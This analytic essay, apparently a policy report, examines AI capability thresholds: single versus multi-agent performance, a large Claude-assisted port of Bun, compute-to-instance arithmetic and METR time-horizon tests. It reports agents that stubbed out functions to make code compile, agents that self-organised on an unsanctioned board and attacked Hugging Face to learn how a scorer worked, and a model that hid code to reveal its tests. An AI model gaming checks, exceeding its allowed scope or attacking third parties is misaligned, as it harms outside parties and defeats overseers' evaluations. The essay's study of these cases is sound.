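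Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why teams may do no better. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. Information theory then gives:

**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

Here I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that uses all the material perfectly should do at least as well as a team that relies on summaries.

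The researchers tested this on questions that require several linked facts, using five team designs and budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a two-agent debate, averaged 38.8%. Single agents matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. But when the researchers masked or replaced 70% of the tokens in the material, a team that worked step by step did better than a single agent.

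The inequality assumes the team has no information the single agent lacks, so it does not cover a team whose members each read different documents or run different experiments, as the financial agents did. Tran and Kiela also gave their agents no tools.

More importantly for thresholds, both studies divided a fixed budget among more agents, whereas the owner of Deployment B has a million times the budget of one instance, and the question is what that larger total can do. If a single agent gets the same result from the same number of tokens, total tokens are a better measure of a deployment than the number of copies. A million instances could still do more than one, because a single instance could not use that many tokens in the same time.

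The experiments were also small. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, using an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. They note that they did not establish how groups much larger than this would behave.

### Porting Bun

A software project from May 2026 shows what a larger group of instances can do under good conditions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to about 64 instances working at once.

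He first spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide, then tried the process on three files. For each file, one instance translated it, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. When the first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow sorted them by file and divided them among the 64 instances.

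Bun already had an unusually good test suite, with more than 60,000 tests and over a million checks. The suite worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed.

Coordinating the instances was harder than the division of labour suggests. About two minutes into the first full run, they began interfering with each other's work in the shared code. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the instances among four separate working copies. Later, some instances got code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, so he changed the reviewers' instructions. He monitored the process for most of the 11 days, so the port is evidence of what one skilled engineer can do with many instances, not of what instances can do alone.

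Sixty-four instances running continuously for 11 days would be about 16,900 instance-hours. One instance would need almost two years to work that many hours, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year. Using many instances therefore mainly made the project faster. A per-instance test might have shown that the model could translate a file or fix a compiler error, but not that a group could finish the whole project in 11 days.

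The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. He claims that Anthropic was already using the new Bun in its products, and Willison (2026) found a version number in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that supports this. The version number does not verify the cost or the estimate of human labour.

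Despite a million checks, the port also introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. In one, a line of code that looked almost the same in both languages ran in debug builds of the new version but was left out of release builds.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were each supposed to work alone organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

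Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent did much of the coordinating and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to other agents. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

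METR also found that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. An agent working alone has little reason to take such a risk because it can't use what it learned once it has failed, whereas in a group other agents can.

This is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale without a person organising them, but much weaker evidence about how many agents are needed. Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, or gave one agent the whole group's token budget, so it is unclear whether the attack needed 700 agents or could have succeeded with 20. The agents were also capable individually, so the case does not show that many weak instances can replace a strong one. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, and its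 data left out a small part of the activity.

The group's members also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them worked on ways around this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented it. Having more agents did not correct the error, because they all reasoned from the same false assumption.

The number of agents launched may have mattered more than the number that joined in. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start an unsanctioned message board. A test of 100 separate agents would miss this behaviour 99% of the time, but a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such agent, and the others would then only have to find its board to join in.

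### When a per-instance test understates the risk

A per-instance test is most misleading when success is obvious and failure has few consequences. Self-replication partly fits, because it is easy to tell whether a copy is running on a new server. A model that manages it once in a hundred attempts might look safe in a short test and still succeed if many instances try. But each failure may alert the people who run the servers, which would make later attempts less likely to work.

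The test also understates the risk from large projects that split into small, checkable pieces, like the Bun port, especially if the danger depends on how quickly someone can finish the whole project. It likewise understates the risk from rare behaviour that only one instance needs to start.

Testing a single instance does not understate the risk much if every copy lacks the same essential knowledge, if each step depends closely on the last, or if nobody can tell which results are right. The same is true if one instance can already cause the harm, because the test will detect the danger and the number of instances affects only how much harm follows.

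Evaluators can close part of the gap by giving the instance under test the tools, retries and helpers it would have in use. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi argues that tests of single model calls miss abilities that appear only when a system combines many calls with tools. He supports this with a hypothetical hacking agent, not an experiment. The Bun port suggests he is right about some software work, but Kim and colleagues found that a team can also do much worse than one agent. Evaluators therefore cannot account for teamwork by adding a fixed margin to a single instance's score.

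In AI research, instances can try many ways to make training code faster and measure each result within minutes, but a new training method may take weeks to test. This difference matters for version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which relied on a test of two-to-eight-hour tasks to rule out a 1,000-fold yearly gain in effective compute.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of when that assumption holds. If hardware grows at its usual 4.2-fold a year, research would have to contribute a factor of about 240 instead of its usual 8.4, so it would have to go about 2.6 times as fast. No number of short-task instances could achieve this if they could neither do nor speed up the work that takes more than about 39% of research time (1 ÷ 2.6). Such work could plausibly take that much time, since researchers have to wait for large training runs, but testing the model alone cannot establish that it does.

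## How does computing power translate into copies and work done?

The number of instances a developer can run at once depends on how many operations its chips can perform and how many each instance needs. To write one token, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. So:

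**instances = (peak operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per instance)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a developer's chips have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second and run at 10% utilisation, so they deliver 10¹⁹. Its model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An instance that writes 50 tokens per second then needs 10¹³ operations per second. The chips can therefore run one million instances, the size of Deployment B.

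Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them would together perform roughly 10²⁰. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The other inputs are uncertain. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI (October 2025), estimates how much work OpenAI's chips could do. It assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% and 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters for GPT-5. The table applies those ranges to the example, with a wide range of speeds.

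| Assumption changed | Value giving fewer instances | Instances | Value giving more instances | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (10%) | 5% | 500,000 | 30% | 3 million |
| Active parameters (100 billion) | 300 billion | 333,000 | 50 billion | 2 million |
| Tokens per second (50) | 200 | 250,000 | 10 | 5 million |
| All three together | | 42,000 | | 30 million |

The same chips could therefore run 42,000 instances or 30 million. Agents need no operations while they wait for programs to finish, so if every instance writes only half the time, twice as many can be open at once. Reading reduces the number that can run, because each new token of input takes about as many operations as a token of output. An agent that reads nine new tokens for every one it writes needs ten times as many operations as the formula gives.

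### Memory and speed

Memory often limits how many agents can run at once, even when the chips could perform more operations. Each instance keeps the processed form of its context in the chips' fast memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess everything before each new token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a million instances sharing 100,000 chips could have at most 8 gigabytes each, and less after making room for the model's weights. If each instance needed 20 gigabytes for a long context, the chips could hold at most 400,000 instances. Operators can move some of this data to slower storage, as SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes, but the agents slow down if this isn't done efficiently.

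Epoch AI now estimates this kind of capacity directly. Its Inference Performance Index models how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has about 262,000 tokens of context in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Updating a count of agents from peak operations alone would therefore have captured little more than half of the growth.

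The index is a model of the hardware. When Epoch AI checked it against the open model Kimi K3, measured throughput on one type of chip was about half the prediction, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the work. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next generation of chips brings a smaller improvement than the last.

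Running each copy faster also reduces the number that can run at once. A chip can read the model's weights from memory once and use them for many requests, so it produces more in total when it serves many users slowly. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains this trade-off, and figures in Morph's *InferenceX, explained* indicate its size. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 216 tokens per second when it handled a single request, and 40 per second for each of 64 simultaneous requests. The total for 64 requests was 2,560 tokens per second, about twelve times as high, although the two runs used different Nvidia chips. Utilisation and speed in the formula are therefore not independent, and an owner who wants very fast copies gets fewer of them than simple division suggests.

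AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The same token output would be enough for 50 million copies at human speed. A threshold based on the number of copies, if set at ten million, would cover the slower fleet but not the faster one.

### Running a model and training it

At 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, the million-instance fleet performs 8.64 × 10²³ operations a day. It reaches 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for training, in under 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days.

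Training usually uses more of a chip's capacity than running a model does. At 40% utilisation, the same hardware could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A developer could spend a month training a model, then use the same amount of compute running it for four months.

Real deployments are already larger than this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day in autumn 2025. At that rate, they would take 50 days to match the training of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run then known, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But OpenAI was spreading that capacity over all its models, so the comparison does not show how much computing power any one model used.

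### How many copies exist on launch day

Once training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run the new model. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the training clusters he expected by about 2027 would support "millions of instances", each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the estimate in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

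A short derivation makes numbers of this size less surprising. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data, while writing a token takes two. If utilisation is the same for both, then:

**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)**

The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model needs more chips both to train and to run. With 10 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training and 13 tokens (about ten words) per second, the result is about 270,000 copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate from the researcher Tom Davidson of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words per second. He expected ten times as many for GPT-5.

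In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such estimates fail if models get better by thinking for longer, which takes more tokens per task. His example is a model that needs 100 times more inference compute per task. On launch day, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that got its ability from pre-training.

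Ord notes that an increase in the compute needed per task can be treated as a loss of copies or of speed. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 10 to 100 million people. If every task takes 100 times the compute, that falls to between 100,000 and one million people, whether the owner runs fewer copies or slower ones. An input threshold might not reflect this drop. If the extra compute goes into 100 parallel drafts of each answer, a million processes are still running, but they finish fewer tasks.

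The 1% figure is probably too low, because the alternative model would also need more compute to run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of Ord's essay, gives a rule of thumb that 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training (10 to the power of 0.7 × 2). Developers commonly increase model size and training data by about the same factor, so the model would be about five times larger and use about five times as much compute per token. The difference in the number of tasks would then be about 20-fold, not 100-fold.

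Ord also concludes that each tenfold increase in inference could make the first human-level systems up to ten times more expensive, perhaps more expensive than the people they could replace. Governments and safety researchers might then have time to study such systems before they had much effect. During that time, a model could cross a per-instance threshold while remaining far below an outcome threshold, particularly one with a cost limit like Anthropic's.

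### Falling costs

The reply to Ord is that inference gets cheaper. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI has argued that costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found about the same range for the price of reaching a given benchmark score. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman calculated a faster decline of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, in the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

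If the cost per task falls 13-fold a year, a 100-fold increase is reversed in about 22 months. If it falls fivefold a year, that takes almost three years. Both times assume a fixed budget. Some of the saving comes from cheaper chips, so a cluster that nobody upgrades would take longer to run as many copies as it did before the increase.

The price also falls only for performance that models have already reached. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Each new leading model may therefore start with few copies, as Ord expects, while copies of its predecessor multiply. For a threshold, the useful quantity is how long a model takes to go from few copies to many. Over two years, the number of copies that the same spending can run might grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

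Current estimates of how many AI agents the world's hardware could run support Amodei's "millions" of copies, but not the speed or level of intelligence he had in mind. In October 2026 Epoch AI calculated that memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents running leading models, or billions running efficient open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, but a developer with a tenth of that memory could still run roughly 3 to 17 million agents on leading models.

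### From copies to work

A million instances running for a full day work 24 million agent-hours. At 50 tokens per second each, they write 4.3 trillion tokens, which would cost $43 million at $10 per million tokens. Expressing this as human work requires a conversion rate, and Epoch AI considered three in its estimate for OpenAI.

One rate uses thinking speed. People think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Another uses METR's timed software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and one million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. The last compares the chips with the human brain, on the assumption that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Applied to the million-instance fleet, they give very different answers:

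| Exchange rate | Human workers matched |
|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 18 million |
| Tokens used on timed tasks | 540,000 to 5.4 million |
| Operations in a brain | 10,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two rates and estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks the models can already do. The rate based on timed tasks seems the most relevant of the three to autonomy because it starts from finished work, but it comes from software tasks and may not hold for other kinds of work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out that the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is still poorly measured.

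The choice of unit can also change which of several fleets looks largest. Here are three hypothetical ones, measured over an hour:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per instance | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Tokens needed per skilled-human hour | 1 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $4 | $20 |
| **Agent-hours** | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
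| **Tokens** | 72 billion | 144 billion | 18 billion |
| **Human-equivalent hours** | 72,000 | 144,000 | 180,000 |
| **Spending** | $144,000 | $576,000 | $360,000 |

The fleets rank in a different order under each unit. The small model's fleet has the most agent-hours but does the least work. The large model's fleet does the most work despite writing the fewest tokens, because it needs so few for each task.

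Another problem with counting tokens is that agents mostly reread text the model has already processed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 and people used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, meaning that the model had processed them before, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. That leaves at most 1.1 trillion new tokens. Cached tokens cost much less than new ones but still occupy memory, so a rule could reasonably include or exclude them, and including them would make the total several times larger.

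Spending is easier to audit, but the amount of work a dollar buys changes quickly. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a fixed dollar limit allows 13 times as much work after twelve months. Company totals also combine running models with other uses. Epoch AI estimated that only about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models in autumn 2025, and the rest to training and experiments.

Human-equivalent hours come closest to throughput as the first section defined it, but they are the hardest to measure. They would be the natural choice for a threshold on automated research if AI work could be reliably converted into human hours. Agent-hours and tokens are more practical as early signals, provided that the rule specifies the model and how fast it runs.

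### Fixing the budget at the payroll

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a measure that avoids counting copies. He defines AI as accelerating AI research labour by a factor of *Y* if it benefits the company as much as having its employees run *Y* times faster. He allows the company to spend as much on inference for AI assistance as on salaries, and to take a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt its work to the new system. The baseline is staff with only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023.

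Like Anthropic's cost limit, the budget can be converted into a number of copies. In the example above, an instance writes 180,000 tokens an hour, which costs $1.80 at $10 per million tokens. A company with 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each could pay for about 63,000 instances around the clock. The full fleet of a million would cost almost $16 billion a year, 16 times the payroll, so most of the work it could do would exceed the budget and not count.

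Fixing the budget makes models comparable, since a company can't raise a model's score by buying more chips. For the same reason, it can understate what a company with a very large budget could do. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would spend about $40 billion a year, enough to pay 40,000 people $1 million each. Much of that compute serves customers or trains models, but Anthropic could move some of it to research.

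Greenblatt compares AI assistance to making employees faster, not to adding more of them. Having ten times as many researchers is usually worth less than having the same researchers work ten times as fast, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that this coordination could limit progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Many slow copies therefore score lower on Greenblatt's measure than their total human-equivalent hours would suggest.

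Greenblatt measures only labour, which he prefers because overall progress also depends on things that have little to do with the model, such as how scarce compute is. Anthropic's acceleration clause includes those things, so a model could make labour five times faster without meeting it. By Amdahl's law, if half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, a fivefold speedup in labour makes research as a whole only about 1.7 times faster.

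It is hard to say which work should count as labour. Developers already train reasoning models with the help of other models, which generate data and grade answers. Employees working twice as fast might not have been able to replace that help, so even a fairly weak model could appear to have doubled research labour. Greenblatt proposes counting only work that employees do or would typically do. But a model could then be mediocre at the work that counts and still cause rapid progress by mass-producing training exercises for its successors. One suggested fix is to let a model also meet the threshold if AI progress as a whole becomes more than 1.5 times faster.

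## How reliably can one instance's ability be measured, and how can the test be gamed?

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure what one instance of it can do. The evaluator needs the model, some tasks and a computing budget, but no forecast of how many customers will run the model. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with ten business days of remote access before its release, when there were no customers' instances to count.

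The test result also still applies if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the ability that the test measured. The number of instances the developer runs can't be used to predict how many the thief will run.

Evaluators can also repeat the same tests on one model after another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so critics can recalculate its results, as two did in autumn 2026.

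### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so two successful attempts of two and eight hours would give four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

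METR then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjusts this setup on a few practice tasks. The model makes six independent attempts at each task in a separate test set, within a limit on tokens and time, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Reviewers check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

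Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the 50% time horizon and *b* a number that sets how steeply success falls, the curve has the form:

**P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]**

When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, and it can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply b is about 0.58. Extending the curve would give a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of under ten seconds, though METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability.

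Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance. The objection is good if the threshold concerns replacing employees, who rarely fail half their assignments. It matters less for self-replication, where one success may be enough. A per-instance threshold therefore has to specify a success rate, and the right rate depends on the consequences of failure.

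A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed about a third every time, with mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so Deployment B could finish them all in an hour without increasing its time horizon.

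### Too few long tasks

A rough measurement is good enough when its whole range lies well below the level of concern. For example, in November 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

Newer models are harder to measure because they fail fewer tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its upper limit, but only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR's estimate of 12 hours came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. That range includes 40 hours, so the test could not settle whether the model had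 crossed a threshold of one working week.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one work week. That would make it comparable to the model in Deployment A. The article gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

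At that pace, a model would go from week-long to month-long tasks in about seven months, and METR would need a harder suite again. At $150 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $24,000. Three successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost about $1.4 million, not counting failed attempts.

The human times are a weak point because METR's calculation treats each one as exact, although some rest on very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

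This is more reassuring for forecasters than for anyone enforcing a threshold, because a threshold depends on the horizon itself. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date on which a model seems to cross the threshold by almost five months.

Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Counting past doublings of the horizon could therefore mislead a developer about how far its system is from a threshold.

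### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these runs:

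| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Whether the model would cross a 40-hour threshold depends on which row one chooses. Counting the cheating runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The cheating is also relevant evidence, since finding a way around a test environment takes some of the skills needed to escape other restrictions.

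METR considered none of the three figures robust, so the per-instance test was no longer enough by itself to determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR concluded that the model did not meet it, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

### Test tasks and real work

Automatic scoring makes a test easy to repeat, but much of a researcher's work has no automatic score. The November update included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

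Results from inside companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

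Naam compares 80% horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours on METR's tasks, while AI models' horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, by Naam's adjusted estimate, and nine minutes at Google. The figures come from different models and different ways of timing people. METR times newcomers to a task, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, which would account for much of the gap.

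If a threshold concerns automated AI research, results on real research are better evidence than results on self-contained puzzles. But a developer can collect results on real research only after its staff have used the model for some time, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Making a test more like real work therefore gives up some of the main advantages of testing a single instance.

The tasks in METR's original study also involved no other autonomous agents, according to a METR statement that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Such a test cannot show whether a model would join a message board like the one OpenAI's agents set up before the Hugging Face attack.

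### How the budget changes the score

Longer tasks also take more tokens. At the rate Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a 16-hour task would take between 1.6 million and 16 million tokens. In a test with a limit of two million, a model might fail only because it ran out of tokens, so METR checks whether the model had enough.

Caparelli Piochi notes that small models which reason at length can outperform models 14 times larger at standard settings. A test at one fixed reasoning budget therefore goes out of date if the developer later allows more reasoning, even if the weights stay the same. The scaffold also affects the result. The UK AI Security Institute compared simple agents with the best ones built by outside developers on a set of software bugs. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, and the institute acknowledges that it may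 generally underestimate what models can do.

METR has also tried making the budget part of the result with its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the amount of money at which a model and human experts produce the same improvement. Below that amount, the model produces more improvement for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed had taken roughly $2,500 worth of human work. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the two best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

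The human cost is very uncertain, and this is only one contest. But the unit has an advantage for thresholds because it shows when spending more on the model stops being worthwhile. Real budgets can also be large. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. METR's limit of $10,000 per run would cover less than half a day of use at the 90th percentile, although a researcher's daily total may be spread over many tasks.

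### What counts as one instance in a test

An agent that can start sub-agents makes "one instance" hard to test. Evaluators could allow a single context window, everything that follows from a single user request, or whatever fits within a fixed budget. Suppose a developer can organise the same job in several ways, and the budget in the last column is ten million tokens:

| Design | One context window | One user request | Fixed budget |
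|---|---|---|---|
| One agent using 10 million tokens | Allowed, if it all fits in the window | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ten agents using 1 million each | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| 100 agents using 1 million each | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |

Counting each context window as one instance matches the definition used so far and isolates what one process can do. But it is too narrow for testing products that use helpers, and it is awkward for long tasks. An agent may fill its window, write a summary and continue in a new one, so under a strict reading no single instance would have finished the task.

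Defining an instance as everything one user request starts is closer to how people use these systems, but it sets no upper limit. If one request can start 10,000 helpers, the "per-instance" test measures a whole fleet. A developer could also change the result by making users approve each stage separately, which would split one request into several.

A fixed budget is the most useful of these definitions for a threshold. The system can use one agent or fifty, as long as their total use stays within the budget. The tested unit may then contain several instances, and a very large budget would make this a small aggregate test, but everyone can see where the limit is.

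The budget could match what a person would cost for the same work, as with Greenblatt's payroll limit. A 40-hour task at $150 an hour would cost $6,000, which would buy 600 million tokens at $10 per million. At GPT-5's rate of token use, a single attempt would need only 4 million to 40 million tokens, so this budget would allow many retries and helpers. If the budget is set in dollars, the evaluator would have to repeat the test as prices fall. A budget in tokens makes the test easier to reproduce but gradually stops reflecting what users can afford.

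A test at a single budget doesn't show how the model would score with a larger one. Evaluators can test at several budgets and publish all the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### How a developer can get a low score

Developers usually benefit when their model scores well on a test, but a high score on a danger test can cost them money or delay a release. They could therefore gain from a weak test. A developer could also produce a weak test without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because its team was rushed.

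The simplest way to game the test is to put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform at its best. A poor scaffold or careless instructions can make a capable model fail. An outside tester can do the elicitation independently, and a regulator could require the model to score at least as high in its safety tests as in the developer's product announcements.

Testing with a low reasoning budget has a similar effect. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available in use, run dangerous-capability tests at that level, and support the declaration with technical specifications and logs. This works if the developer controls the servers. Once the weights are public, users set their own budgets and don't have to follow the declaration.

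Developers can also choose tasks that give the score they want. Judging by OpenAI's internal results, a test of writing inference code would give a much lower score than a test of monitoring training runs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at areas such as self-driving and computer use, because ability varies so much by task. METR now expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. One remedy is for an outside body to choose the tasks before the developer has seen any results, and to keep them private so that they don't end up in training data.

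Estimates can remain comparable over time even when the set of tasks changes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

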